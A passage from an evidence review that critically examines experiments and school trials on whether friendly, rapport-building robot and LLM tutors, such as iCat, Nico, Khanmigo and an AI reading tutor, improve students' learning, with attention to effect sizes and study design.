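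The friendly robot also checked six times whether the children were following, asking questions such as "does everything make sense to you so far?" They always said they understood, and the robot replied, "that's great". Their average score straight afterwards was 7 out of 12, so some of them had not understood. Friendly questions were evidently not enough to get these children to admit confusion, at least within 11 minutes of meeting the robot. Similarly, the seventh grader with the human tutor denied having trouble with word problems.

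### A supportive robot that taught better

The clearest result in favour of a friendly robot comes from one of the smallest experiments. In *Expressive Robots in Education*, Saerbeck, Schut and colleagues (2010) had 16 children aged 10 and 11 learn some Toki Pona, an invented language with 118 words, from a cat-shaped robot called iCat. The neutral version of the robot only conveyed the material. The supportive version also smiled at correct answers, looked sad at mistakes, said "we" instead of "you", and offered encouragement such as "Don't worry. I will help you."

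The supportive robot's pupils averaged 3.09 on the language test and the neutral robot's averaged 2.59 (p = 0.002). They also reported more interest and enjoyment (7.68 against 6.80, p = 0.022). The standard deviations on the language test were 0.27 and 0.28, so

d = (3.09 − 2.59) / 0.275 ≈ 1.8.

That is a very large effect, but with about eight children in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 3. The paper also doesn't explain how a test of 15 questions produced averages near 3, or why its statistics have the degrees of freedom for 17 children in two groups, not 16.

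If the effect is real, warmth may not have caused it. The supportive iCat nodded or shook its head as it gave feedback and used its gaze to direct children to the right learning materials. Both behaviours convey information, and a robot could do them without being friendly. The supportive lesson was also longer, averaging about 40 minutes compared with about 35 for the neutral one. Saerbeck and colleagues treat the lesson times as equal because the difference was not significant (p = 0.289), but with only 16 children, a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach significance. An extra 12 per cent of lesson time could account for some of the gain.

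### Matching a student's voice

None of these experiments measured rapport as a relation between child and robot. Nichola Lubold, Erin Walker and Heather Pon-Barry have come closer by giving robots a behaviour that often accompanies rapport between people. Speakers who get on tend to become more alike in pitch, loudness or speed, which linguists call entrainment. Sinha could only observe entrainment in teenagers' speaking rates, but an experimenter can control a robot's voice.

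In an early study, *Effects of Voice-Adaptation and Social Dialogue*, Lubold, Walker and Pon-Barry used a robot that copied the pitch of the student's voice. College students felt more strongly that they were with somebody, but they didn't learn more. Many scored close to the maximum on the final test, which left little room for improvement.

In *Automated Pitch Convergence Improves Learning in a Social, Teachable Robot* (2018), Lubold, Walker and colleagues made the matching gradual for the next version. Seventy-two middle-schoolers spent 30 minutes teaching a Nao robot called Nico to solve ratio problems. Nico began each problem at its normal pitch of about 230 hertz. It then moved to within 50 hertz of the student's average pitch, then within 40, and matched it after more than eight exchanges, although it never shifted more than 75 hertz in total. The researchers chose gradual matching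 because, in Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal's account of rapport, two people become better coordinated over time.

One group taught a version of the robot Nico that matched their pitch, used their names, praised them and said "we". The second group's version talked in the same sociable way but didn't match their pitch, and the third group's did neither. Twelve questions, based on attention, positivity and coordination, measured the students' rapport with the robot.

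The paper reports that participants learned significantly more with the version of Nico that matched pitch and talked sociably. The researchers had also predicted more rapport, but they mention no such increase in their summary of the findings. The experiment is therefore evidence that a social cue can improve learning, but it doesn't show that the cue worked by creating rapport.

Pitch matching may also have helped students learn by getting them to say more. Turns averaged 10.7 words in the sessions with pitch matching, 8.6 in the sessions with sociable talk alone and 8.1 in the plain sessions. Nico's own lines were equivalent in the two sociable versions, so the extra words probably came from students explaining more. Explaining a step in full is a good way to learn it. But the difference in turn length between the two sociable versions is small enough to be due to chance.

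The result may also not apply to tutors, because the students were teaching the robot. A student might try harder for a robot that sounds increasingly like her if it is her pupil rather than her teacher.

In a storytelling activity for children, Kory-Westlund and Breazeal (2019) had a robot try to build rapport by adapting its speech to the child's and disclosing personal information about itself. They started from the premise that rapport in learning has been shown to improve outcomes. This premise is common in research on robots, but the peer-tutoring evidence supports only a weaker claim.

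### When the robot is no longer new

Most children in these experiments had never had a lesson from a robot. The extra excitement or attention that people give a new technology fades as they get used to it. Because of this novelty effect, results from a single lesson don't reliably predict results over a school year, but researchers disagree about whether they are likely to be too high or too low.

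In *Can Less be More?*, Kennedy and colleagues expect a social robot to do better once children are used to it. Saerbeck and colleagues suspect that novelty made the children in their experiment more positive about both versions of the iCat robot. If so, some of that enthusiasm would fade with time.

In *Physical embodiment and anthropomorphism of AI tutors* (2025), Ackermann, Henke and colleagues saw signs of novelty fading within an hour. Fifty-six German students, averaging nearly 18 years old, learned about climate change with Betty's Brain, a program in which students teach a character by drawing a map of causes and effects. A robot tutor gave them a hint every ten minutes. Some students saw only a picture of the robot with written hints, while others also had a real robot in the room that spoke the hints aloud.

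The students rated their enjoyment every ten minutes. In the first half-hour, those with the real robot averaged 2.06 and the others 1.76. In the second half-hour, the averages were 1.72 and 1.59. The early difference was significant in only two of the researchers' four statistical models, and the later difference was not significant in any of them. The physical robot made no significant difference to progress on the task.

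After the session, students rated how warm, trustworthy, likable and friendly the robot was. Those who gave it higher ratings had made less progress (β = −0.35, meaning that a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with progress about a third of a standard deviation lower). Ackermann and colleagues suggest that an overly sociable tutor may distract students.

The causation could equally run the other way, as the researchers acknowledge. The program gave more detailed hints to students whose maps were at most half right and who reported feelings such as boredom. Students who were doing badly therefore tended to get more help, and they may have thought the robot was kinder because of it. The study also measured progress on work students did with the tutor's hints, so it doesn't show how much they would have known without the hints.

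Students who enjoyed the first half-hour more made more progress (β of about 0.3), while enjoyment in the second half-hour had no clear connection with progress. Students in the same group who found the tutor friendlier made less progress. A survey that combined enjoyment and friendliness into a single score for "student experience" would have missed both relationships.

### Robots beside teachers and in place of them

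In *Social robots*, De Winter, Dodou and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest summary of research on whether robots help people learn. Of the 146 studies they found, 78 compared a robot with something else, and these had 4,819 participants. They left out studies that asked people how much they thought they had learned. They also left out studies in which the robot gave hints during the test or told people whether their answers were right, so their results come close to measuring unaided learning.

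The average effect of robots depended heavily on what they were compared with. It was 0.75 against no teaching at all, 0.20 against a tablet, laptop or other virtual interface, and 0.31 against a human teacher. The last figure combines 18 comparisons in which the robot worked alongside a human teacher, where the average was 0.88, with 27 in which it replaced the teacher, where the average was −0.06.

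An effect of 0.88 is large, but warmth is only one of many possible reasons for it. Students with a robot and a teacher had one more source of help than the comparison group. De Winter and colleagues suggest that the robot can run drills and quizzes while the teacher gives students more advanced support. A reliable robot could do that without being warm. The meta-analysis did not compare warmer robots with colder ones, and it excluded results on feelings and attitudes, so it can't show whether students who liked the robot learned more.

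The figure should also be discounted somewhat, because De Winter and colleagues included studies without random assignment and gave small studies the same weight as large ones. The average effect was 0.53 in studies outside Europe and 0.17 in European studies, even though both groups used similar comparisons. The researchers also used a language model to score how positively each paper described its robot, and papers with higher scores reported larger effects (r = 0.47). Good results naturally lead to more positive descriptions, but the researchers also found papers that described poor results favourably.

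The −0.06 does not settle whether rapport helps learning. Students learned about as much on average from a robot as from a human teacher, even though only the human could offer a real relationship. But in routine practice, the robot's patience and consistency may make up for the lack of a relationship, and many of these lessons were too short for students to form much of one with either kind of teacher.

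Some students may prefer not having to protect a relationship with their tutor. In one of the studies that de Winter and colleagues quote, a student felt comfortable practising English with a robot and saying whatever she wanted to it "because she is just a toy". If that feeling is common, making a robot seem more like a person could bring back some of the embarrassment that practising with a robot had removed.

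## Experiments that vary the manner of a language-model tutor

Some experiments vary an LLM tutor's instructions to make its corrections encouraging or neutral. Others keep the wording the same and change only what students believe about who wrote it. Several of these experiments did not measure what students could do without the tutor.

### Encouraging feedback

*Emotionally Enriched Feedback via Generative AI* (Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which 425 participants in higher education received AI feedback that was either neutral or enriched with motivational language. Participants who received the enriched feedback found it more beneficial and had fewer negative feelings, particularly anger. Summarising the trial in *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026)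 add that the praise, encouragement and emojis did not necessarily make students more engaged or improve their work, and that the longer messages may have made students less likely to read to the end.

With two equal groups, a trial of this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.27. The null result on quality is therefore reasonable evidence against a moderate benefit, but not against a small one. The trial also assessed work that students did with feedback, so it measured performance rather than learning. The title of the 2025 journal version, *Emotionally enriched AI-generated feedback: Supporting student well-being without compromising learning*, presents the benefit as one to how students felt. Less anger could still matter later if it keeps students from abandoning the course.

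Yin and colleagues (2025) measured learning in an experiment that kept feedback to a standard length so that the encouraging version wouldn't be longer. Petrova (2025), in *An AI chatbot’s feedback style can alter your brain activity during learning*, reports that encouraging feedback was better for retention, while feedback that made students reflect on their own learning improved their ability to apply what they had learned. Sharmin and colleagues report that encouraging feedback did about as well as neutral feedback on transfer.

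This result fits poorly with Mayer's social agency theory. If a friendly manner makes students try harder to understand, transfer should improve at least as clearly as retention. Perhaps encouragement keeps students attentive enough to remember an answer without leading them to ask why it is right.

Other studies of emotional language provide little evidence about learning. In one by Ortega-Ochoa and colleagues, as described by Sharmin and colleagues, empathic chatbot feedback produced only limited changes in performance, motivation and self-regulation. Another compared fixed, adaptive and no emotional support for learners of English, but measured only the learners' own ratings of how supported they felt and how persistent they were.

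Sharmin and colleagues examined the tone of individual replies from a GPT-4o mini tutor that gave programming help to students in an undergraduate AI course. They used a second language model to find 1,718 moments when a student was still confused after an explanation. The tutor acknowledged the difficulty or offered encouragement in 198 of its replies.

| Student's next message | After encouraging replies | After other replies |
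|---|---|---|
| Signs of understanding | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Confused again | 31.3% | 25.1% |

Neither difference was distinguishable from chance. But nobody assigned these replies at random, and a model may offer most comfort to the students who are most stuck, which would make encouragement look less useful than it is. The measure of understanding is also loose, because it counts students as understanding if they moved on to another topic without sounding confused, and some of them may have given up.

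Two other features of the replies predicted whether students understood. Students had about twice the odds of understanding when a reply included an example, comparison or analogy, and about 20 per cent lower odds for every extra 100 words. The average reply was 442 words long. These data can't establish that length itself lowers the odds, but even if it does, the dozen friendly words in Maya's warm reply would lower hers by only about 3 per cent, while a paragraph of reassurance would lower them more.

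### Sociability and agency

In *When Warmth Hurts Learning*, Wang and Deng (2026) compared AI tutors that had sociability, agency, both, or neither. Sociability improved retention and agency improved transfer, but combining them impaired transfer.

This is a conference poster with a three-sentence abstract, so it deserves much less weight than its title suggests. The abstract gives no sample size, effect sizes or test dates, and it doesn't define sociability or agency. Sociability presumably means friendliness. Agency in psychology usually means acting on one's own initiative, so the agentic tutor may have steered the lesson instead of waiting for questions.

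"Impaired" could also mean either that making an agentic tutor sociable reduced its benefit or that it left students worse off than a plain tutor would have. For example, if students score 50 on transfer with a plain tutor and 60 with an agentic one, a score of 55 with a tutor that is both agentic and sociable would fit the first meaning, and a score of 45 would fit the second. A developer might accept the first result for the sake of better retention, but probably not the second.

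The retention result agrees with Yin and colleagues' experiment, and neither source reports that friendliness by itself improved transfer. Two experiments, one of them barely described, are not enough to establish a pattern, but they are a good reason to test both retention and transfer, because testing retention alone would have favoured the friendly tutor in each case.

### Small talk before the lesson

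If small talk harms learning by interrupting it, having the conversation before the lesson should avoid the problem. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology tried this with university students, as the university describes in *Can an AI ‘Warm-Up’ Match the Power of a Real Classroom?* For eight to ten minutes, some students talked face to face with a human instructor, and others talked with a GPT-4 avatar that copied the instructor's voice and appearance. The conversations covered introductions, students' interests and majors, and how those interests related to the coming topic. Everyone then watched the same 14-minute video lecture in an MRI scanner.

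HKUST's *AI Matches Human Teachers* reports that a chat with either the AI or the human instructor improved learning, and that learning outcomes were statistically indistinguishable between the two. This is among the more favourable results for rapport with an LLM tutor, because the lecture was identical for everyone.

Besides building rapport, however, the conversation gave students a reason to pay attention and something to connect the lecture to, because they had just discussed how the topic related to their interests. A written exercise on the same question might help as much. To separate the effect of rapport from the effect of relating the topic to students' interests, researchers could add a group that has an equally friendly chat about something unrelated to the lecture.

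Connecting material to students' interests has had mixed results elsewhere. *Interaction Effects Between Learner Characteristics and Dialogue Format* (2026) reports an experiment in which 180 university students studied textbook chapters, some of which a language model had turned into podcasts with a host and an expert. Students enjoyed the podcasts more than reading. They also learned more from podcasts personalised to details such as their major and interests, but only in some subjects. The podcasts therefore seem to have increased enjoyment more reliably than learning, though students could not talk to the host or expert.

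### One tutor under two names

A student in one of the robot studies spoke freely to a robot because it was "just a toy". *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* tested how much such beliefs matter by giving 27 introductory computer science students two text-chat sessions of about half an hour. Students believed that one tutor was a person and the other an AI, but the same researcher typed the messages in both sessions, using the same protocol of greetings, hints and praise. The order varied between students, and from the eleventh student onwards the researcher didn't know whether the tutor was labelled a person or an AI.

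After each session, the students rated their tutor. The table gives the median scores.

| Rating | Maximum | "Human" tutor | "AI" tutor | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for making their own choices | 36 | 29 | 27 | 0.079 |
| Feeling competent | 12 | 10 | 10 | 0.805 |
| Feeling connected to the tutor | 24 | 19 | 16 | 0.038 |
| Enjoyment | 12 | 11 | 10 | 0.048 |

Because they made four comparisons, the researchers required a p-value below 0.0125, and none of the differences met that threshold. The interviews partly support the difference in connection. Eleven students questioned whether an AI could offer genuine care or connection, and one objected to its "haha", saying "I know you're not actually laughing". Others accepted the encouragement without questioning it. One felt more capable after the AI's compliments, and another welcomed praise from either tutor.

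When interviewed, these students said they cared whether the messages came from a human or an AI, whereas under Reeves and Nass's media equation the label would hardly matter. The study had no check on whether they believed the labels, though, and several thought the "human" sounded like an AI. Their doubts may have reduced the differences.

The researchers did not test learning, but some behaviour the students reported could affect it. Five students felt more pressure with the "human". One of them didn't want to overwhelm a person with questions, and another said the pressure made them try harder. Seven explained themselves more fully to the "AI" because they expected a person to fill in gaps. Working out exactly what to ask can help a student learn, but three students let the "AI" organise their thoughts for them. Believing that no human is there might therefore help Maya if she usually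 hides her confusion, but hurt her if she works mainly to impress people.

### Feedback said to come from a person

Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, ran a larger experiment on labels. They recruited 150 adults online for a tutorial on drawing with code, and analysed the results of the 148 who submitted any code. At four checkpoints, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote feedback on each person's program, following the same instructions about tone and structure for everyone. One group received the feedback after five seconds and knew that an AI had written it. A second group knew the same but waited 60 seconds. The third also waited 60 seconds but was told that the feedback came from a human teaching assistant.

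People who believed in the assistant spent an average of 948 seconds on each module, 28 per cent longer than the 741 seconds spent by the AI group with the same delay (d = 0.61, p = 0.013). The difference did not meet the stricter threshold of 0.01 that Morris and Maes had set in advance for five related measures. People who believed in the assistant rated the feedback as no more helpful than the AI group did.

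However, 23 of the 50 people in the third group did not believe the story, and Morris and Maes excluded them from this comparison, which left 27. They had planned the exclusion in advance, but it still undoes part of the benefit of random assignment, because it removed the more suspicious people from the third group and not from the AI group. Morris and Maes also asked about belief only after the tutorial, so people who had enjoyed it may have been more likely to believe that a person had helped them.

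The disbelievers' results allow an estimate of the label's effect on everyone who saw it. The table shows differences from the AI group with the same delay, in standard deviations. The last row is approximate because it is a weighted average of the other two.

| People told that a human wrote the feedback | Time on task | Code length | Code complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed it or were unsure (27) | +0.61 | +0.33 | +0.22 |
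| Did not believe it (23) | −0.70 | −0.82 | −0.77 |
| All 50 | about 0 | −0.20 | −0.24 |

On average, people did not work longer when told that a person was involved, and their programs were, if anything, slightly shorter and simpler. The label may have encouraged believers and discouraged disbelievers by similar amounts. Or it may have had no effect, and more motivated people may have been more likely to believe it. Believers and disbelievers had similar experience, ages and attitudes to AI before the tutorial, which counts somewhat against the second explanation, but groups this small could easily differ in ways that a short survey doesn't measure.

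Morris draws a stronger conclusion in *The Motivation Ceiling*, an essay published under the name caitlinmaking. She argues that making AI tutors seem more human could backfire, because students invest less when they suspect a system of faking a connection. The experiment only weakly supports this conclusion. Participants were reacting to a false claim about who wrote the feedback, and an openly artificial tutor can be friendly without making one. They also all received the same mix of encouragement and correction, so the experiment doesn't compare warm feedback with neutral feedback.

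This experiment also had no unaided test. People received feedback while they wrote the programs, and it is unclear whether spending an extra three and a half minutes on a module taught them anything. An older experiment by Lipnevich and Smith, which Morris and Maes discuss, came closer to measuring a useful outcome. College students improved their essays when they received detailed feedback, whether they thought it came from an instructor or a computer, and the detail mattered more than praise. In follow-up research, some students who believed a computer had written the feedback discounted its praise, assuming that everyone received the same praise.

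### Liking an agent and taking its advice

Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four experiments by Sidney Scott-Sharoni on whether people follow the AI agents they like. None involved tutoring, but participants in the first faced a choice like that of a student whose tutor corrects an answer. They answered trivia questions, saw an agent's answer and decided whether to change their own. The more humanlike they thought the agent was, the less often they changed their answers.

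In the second experiment, people faced moral decisions, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges them. They liked a humanlike voice agent better but listened more to a robotic one. In the third, a game in which players could cooperate or retaliate, people became less cooperative over time with the humanlike agent but not with the robotic one. In the fourth, a self-driving car simulation, people did not consistently obey either kind. Scott-Sharoni's explanation is automation bias, a tendency to think of machines as more objective than people.

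If the same thing happens in tutoring, a humanlike tutor would have more trouble persuading Maya that 3x + 4 = 18 is wrong. But in the experiment with pedagogical agents, students accepted criticism more readily when the agent had told them a little about itself. The tasks may explain the difference, since a student expects a tutor to know the subject, while a trivia player has no particular reason to defer to a chatty agent.

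Students would not always learn more by obeying the tutor more, because language models make mistakes. A student who abandons a correct answer because the tutor sounded objective has learned something false. An experiment on this question should include some wrong corrections and measure how often students accept the right ones and how often they reject the wrong ones.

### The tutor that students rated lower

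*Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues, 2026) compared two tutors in a graduate robotics course in Switzerland. Both ran on GPT-5 and drew on the same course materials. One answered requests with questions that led students to reason towards a solution. The other checked each request before answering. If a student was vague or only asked for a solution, this tutor suggested two better versions of the request, and the student could choose one or write a new one.

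The researchers randomly assigned students to one of two tutors for three lab sessions. In each session, students took a test immediately before and after programming for 75 minutes with the tutor available. Learning did not differ between the groups in the first two sessions. In the third, which 66 students attended, the group with the questioning tutor gained significantly more. Yet students rated the other tutor higher for helping them learn (d = 0.5) and write useful prompts (d = 0.6).

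The learning result needs careful interpretation because the groups did not start at the same level. The table shows average scores for the third session, reconstructed from the published model. A score of 0 is the average across students on each test, and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning tutor | −0.27 | 0.14 |
| Prompt-refining tutor | 0.25 | −0.06 |

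The questioning group started 0.52 standard deviations behind the other group and finished 0.20 ahead, a relative gain of 0.72. Some of this gain may be chance, as with the expressive robot's pupils, who also started low, so it probably overstates the tutor's advantage. If the groups were about the same size, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the final difference runs from about −0.3 to 0.7.

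The experiment is still direct evidence that ratings can mislead. It randomly assigned students to tutors, had them rate how well their tutor helped them learn, and tested how much they had learned. A developer who relied on the ratings would choose the prompt-refining tutor with some confidence, but its students learned less by the published measure and their final scores were no higher. Even if the questioning tutor did not cause the whole gain, the test scores show no sign of the advantage that students perceived in the prompt-refining tutor. Deslauriers and colleagues found a similar reversal in physics classes with human instructors.

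The ratings may reflect how easy each tutor was to use. In the third session, students copied 17 of the prompt-refining tutor's 35 suggestions unchanged, which is quicker than answering a series of questions. Students with the questioning tutor did worse on the programming tasks in the first session, by 0.8 standard deviations, but not in the later two. They rated the tutor at the end of the course and may have remembered that frustrating start. A one-session trial would have shown lower performance, no extra learning and probably poor reviews, so a developer might have dropped the questioning tutor before any benefits appeared.

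Some of those benefits may have lasted. In a three-week project after the labs, 52 students used an ordinary chatbot that neither questioned them nor corrected their prompts. Of those who had used the questioning tutor, 13 out of 29 mostly asked for explanations, compared with 4 out of 23 from the other group. Project teams with more students who mostly asked for explanations did better in an oral exam on the underlying theory than teams with more students who mainly asked for help with errors. This is a correlation, and students who want to understand a subject probably ask for explanations and do well in exams whichever tutor they use.

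Brender and colleagues varied how the tutors taught but did not vary their warmth. A questioning tutor can also be kind, and this experiment provides no evidence that Maya would learn less from a kind one.

### What experts can tell from a transcript

Teachers might be better judges than students, since they know what good tutoring looks like. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 35 people with teaching experience to compare excerpts from 210 pairs of tutoring chats about grade-school mathematics. Each pair had one chat with a human tutor and one with an LLM tutor, but the raters didn't know that AI was involved. They preferred the LLM tutor for empathy, conciseness and the way it guided students towards an answer. Its small lead in engagement could have been due to chance.

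The most striking result was for empathy, where 80 per cent of the raters chose the LLM tutor more often than the human one. The average margin was modest, though. Of the five people who rated each pair, an average of about 2.8 chose the LLM tutor and 2.2 chose the human.

The human tutors also had less reason to be kind. They knew that a language model was playing the student, so a curt reply would not discourage anyone. They had no spell-checker, and their typing errors may have put the raters off. Each excerpt was only five turns long, and the study could not measure learning because it had no real students.

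The raters' good general impression of the LLM tutor seems to have influenced their judgement of particular qualities. They rated it as more concise, although its full conversations had more turns in 135 pairs and fewer in only 68. Warm wording could similarly affect judgements of teaching. Someone reading Maya's friendly correction might think the explanation is clearer than in the neutral version, even though the mathematics is the same.

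Students who know that a tutor is an AI may also find its replies less empathic than readers who don't know the source. Morris and Maes cite an experiment by Rubin and colleagues in which people rated identical replies as less empathic when they were labeled as AI-written. Some students similarly wondered whether a robot could care about them.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to compare expert opinion with learning. The study had 2,383 participants, mostly students aged 18 to 23. For an hour, some prepared for the GRE, an American test for graduate-school applicants, with an expert human tutor on a live video call, some prepared with one of 13 AI tutors by text chat, and some watched unrelated videos. Everyone then took a test with new questions and no help.

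Students with an AI tutor gained 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched the videos. They gained 0.58 points less than students with a human tutor, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 2.18 points less to 1.03 more. The human tutors had faces, voices and a real interest in the person on the call, but this did not give them a large overall advantage over typed messages in learning within the hour. These qualities may still have helped, because the AI tutors could have made up for lacking them in other ways, such as by producing practice problems on demand.

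In a separate part of the study, 51 expert tutors judged the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems, and the researchers scored the conversations for good teaching habits, such as asking students to explain their reasoning. Students taught by some models that scored poorly on these measures still gained as much as those taught by human tutors. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a research review, also concludes that fluent dialogue and high scores for teaching quality are not enough to show that students learn.

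Northcutt and colleagues suspect that faster replies made up for weaker teaching. In the mathematics sessions, students sent more messages when the AI replied faster, students who sent more messages solved more practice problems correctly, and those who solved more problems gained more on the test. These are correlations, and they did not hold in the verbal sessions. Morris and Maes, who assigned the delay at random, found that people who waited a minute for AI feedback then wrote more complex programs than those who waited five seconds (d = 0.55, p = 0.008). A pause may give students time to think about an open-ended project, but in an hour of test practice it may just leave them time for fewer problems.

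## Trials in schools: does more use of an AI tutor bring more learning?

In most of the experiments described so far, students had little choice about using the tutor. In a school they can ignore it, and many do. The best practical argument for rapport is that anything that brings these students back should help, even if a friendly tutor teaches no more per minute than a neutral one. This argument assumes that low use is what holds students back, that warmth raises use, and that students learn from the extra use. Several recent trials measured both use and learning, but none randomly assigned students to warmer or colder tutors. They therefore provide evidence about whether more use improves learning, but not about whether warmth increases use.

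### One click away

Khanmigo is the LLM tutor of Khan Academy, a non-profit that provides online lessons and exercises. It asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of Khanmigo in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school. Students in those grades who were behind in mathematics used Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their daily remedial sessions. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, many of which included other practice software. For most of the trial, students opened Khanmigo by clicking an icon beside the exercise.

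Students in the chosen grades practised for about 30 minutes a week. On the district's regular mathematics test, they gained 0.062 standard deviations more per school year than students in the other grades, a difference just short of statistical significance. In the second year, when they practised more, the difference was 0.084 standard deviations, which is statistically significant.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, who founded the organisation but had no part in the trial, prefers an estimate of 0.14 for the effect on a student who stayed in the sessions for the whole second year. Students left the sessions when their scores improved, so the researchers scaled the effect up to allow for those who had gone. This assumes that students stop benefiting once they leave. If some of the benefit lasts, 0.14 is too high.

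For 563 students in the second year, the researchers could match every message to the exercise the student was doing at the time. Of these students, 96 per cent messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the typical student did not use it on two practice days out of three. Even among exercise sessions that included a mistake, the median share with any message was 17 per cent. The table shows what students sent.

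| Message to Khanmigo | Share |
|---|---|
| Bare answer to one of its questions | 39.4% |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal reply such as "idk", or request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

The bare answers may show that students made little effort, but a tutor that keeps asking short questions will naturally get short answers.

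Oreopoulos and Low conclude that lack of engagement, rather than lack of access, limits AI tutoring. Khan told Chalkbeat that the trial had highlighted "how much motivation matters". The researchers also suggest that students might talk more with a tutor that adapted its manner, including its humour and encouragement, to each of them. This is the practical argument for rapport, but it is an idea for future tutors that their trial did not test.

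Students may have ignored Khanmigo for reasons that a friendlier manner wouldn't change. Angel Chung, a doctoral student at the Wharton School, told The Hechinger Report that students "usually don't know what they don't know" and so can't ask the right questions. Maya might get 3(x + 4) = 18 wrong, assume she had made an arithmetic slip, and try again without asking for help. Students may also find guessing faster than working through a string of guiding questions. Warmth would help most if students stayed away because they were embarrassed or found the tutor cold, but the logs don't record why they stayed away.

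In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat open by default shortly after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students sent a message, either overall or after mistakes, so having to click to open the chat was probably not what kept students from using it more. Among students still in the sessions, weekly practice rose from 42 to 48 minutes during the second year, while the number of chats stayed at about 2.6 a week.

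### The practice or the tutor

The students had both an AI tutor and a well-organised set of exercises, and the gain could have come from either, because the trial had no group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo. For comparison, Oreopoulos and Low used an earlier analysis by Eames and colleagues, who estimated the effect of Khan Academy alone from differences in practice time between classrooms. Eames and colleagues found an average gain of 0.0047 standard deviations per hour, and 0.0086 in the classrooms that turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently.

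Students in the Tennessee trial averaged 10.8 hours of practice in the second year. At the rates Eames and colleagues found, that much practice would produce

10.8 × 0.0047 ≈ 0.05 to 10.8 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.09

standard deviations without any AI. The measured gain of 0.084 is within this range, so the tutor need not have contributed anything. It may still have contributed something. Eames and colleagues found lower returns for weaker students, and everyone in the trial was behind when they joined, so 0.084 is a good result for this group. Close supervision could explain that as easily as the tutor could. The estimate is also too imprecise to separate a small benefit from none.

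A second comparison included only students who had Khanmigo. Those who mastered more skills per week gained more on the test. Each additional weekly chat was associated with a gain of 0.006 standard deviations, a weak link that could equally reflect keener students chatting more. The link disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the number of skills mastered. But if chats help students learn, they probably do so by helping them master skills, so this adjustment would hide that benefit.

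The trial therefore leaves the value of conversation with the tutor largely unknown, because so little of it took place.

### A person beside the child

*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of whether raising engagement is enough to improve learning. It reports two randomised trials of an AI reading tutor for elementary-school children. All the children were supposed to have at least two 30-minute sessions a week. Some worked alone, and others sat in small groups with a human tutor who encouraged them, kept them involved and fixed technical problems but did not teach reading. The human tutors were after-school programme staff in District A and middle-school students who were good at English in District B.

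Sessions with a human tutor began with a ten-minute check-in and ended with a few minutes of reflection, which left 15 minutes for the software. Children working alone had the full 30 minutes. If conversation merely took time away from reading, the children with a human tutor should have read less.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Children in the trial | 174 | 181 |
| Working alone: ever used the AI tutor | 60.7% | 53.3% |
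| Working alone: minutes per week | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Effect of a human tutor on minutes per week | +1.0 | +4.4 |
| Working alone: stories read per week | 0.28 | 1.14 |
| Effect of a human tutor on stories per week | +0.20 | +0.92 |
| Effect on reading score, in standard deviations | −0.052 | −0.129 |

They read 71 per cent more stories in District A and 80 per cent more in District B, but their reading scores at the end of the year did not improve. The estimated effects on scores are slightly negative in both districts, and neither is statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about −0.22 to 0.12 in District A and from −0.41 to 0.15 in District B.

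The children hardly practised more, so this does not prove that engagement fails to produce learning. Robinson and colleagues calculate that a human tutor added about 22 minutes of use over the whole trial in District A and about 98 minutes in District B. The software's provider says that students typically begin to benefit at 30 minutes a week. If an hour of reading practice added as much learning as an hour of the Tennessee students' mathematics practice, which Oreopoulos and Low put at 0.0072 standard deviations, 98 minutes would add about 0.01 standard deviations. The trials could not have detected even an effect ten times that size.

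The trials do show that a large percentage rise in engagement can reflect a small increase in use. A developer could truthfully report that a new feature had raised engagement by 71 per cent when children had gone from reading about one story every four weeks to about one every two.

Children who worked alone used the software in only four or five weeks of trials lasting 14 to 31 weeks. In the weeks when they did use it, they averaged 13 minutes in District A and 26 in District B, which is not far from what the provider recommends, so the main difficulty was getting sessions started. A human tutor did not measurably raise the share of children who ever used the software, and the effect on minutes varied widely between sites. Young children do not usually decide whether a reading session takes place, so the software's manner makes no difference if an adult cancels the session or nobody hands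 out the laptops.

When children did have sessions, having a human tutor with them seems to have helped. But the tutors offered friendliness, supervision and technical help together, so the trials can't show which of these mattered, and a warm AI tutor could provide only some of them.

### What an extra hour is worth

In one field experiment, more use came with a large learning gain. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026), in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, found that supervised support in Indian schools raised Khan Academy use from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week, and mathematics achievement rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks.

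If those weekly averages held throughout, students practiced for about 21 extra hours and gained a little over 0.02 standard deviations per extra hour, roughly three times the gain per hour in Tennessee. The supervisors may have done more than increase practice time, for example by keeping students on suitable exercises. The Tennessee students also gave up other remedial lessons, which often used similar software, and practice software tends to help most where it replaces weak teaching.

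These two rates give a rough idea of what warmth could achieve by bringing students back. In the earlier break-even example, a warm tutor raised Maya's study time by 20 per cent. The same rise would add about 2.2 hours to the 10.8 that Tennessee students practised in the second year. The benefit would then be

2.2 × 0.0072 ≈ 0.016 standard deviations at the Tennessee rate, or

2.2 × 0.024 ≈ 0.05 standard deviations at the Indian rate.

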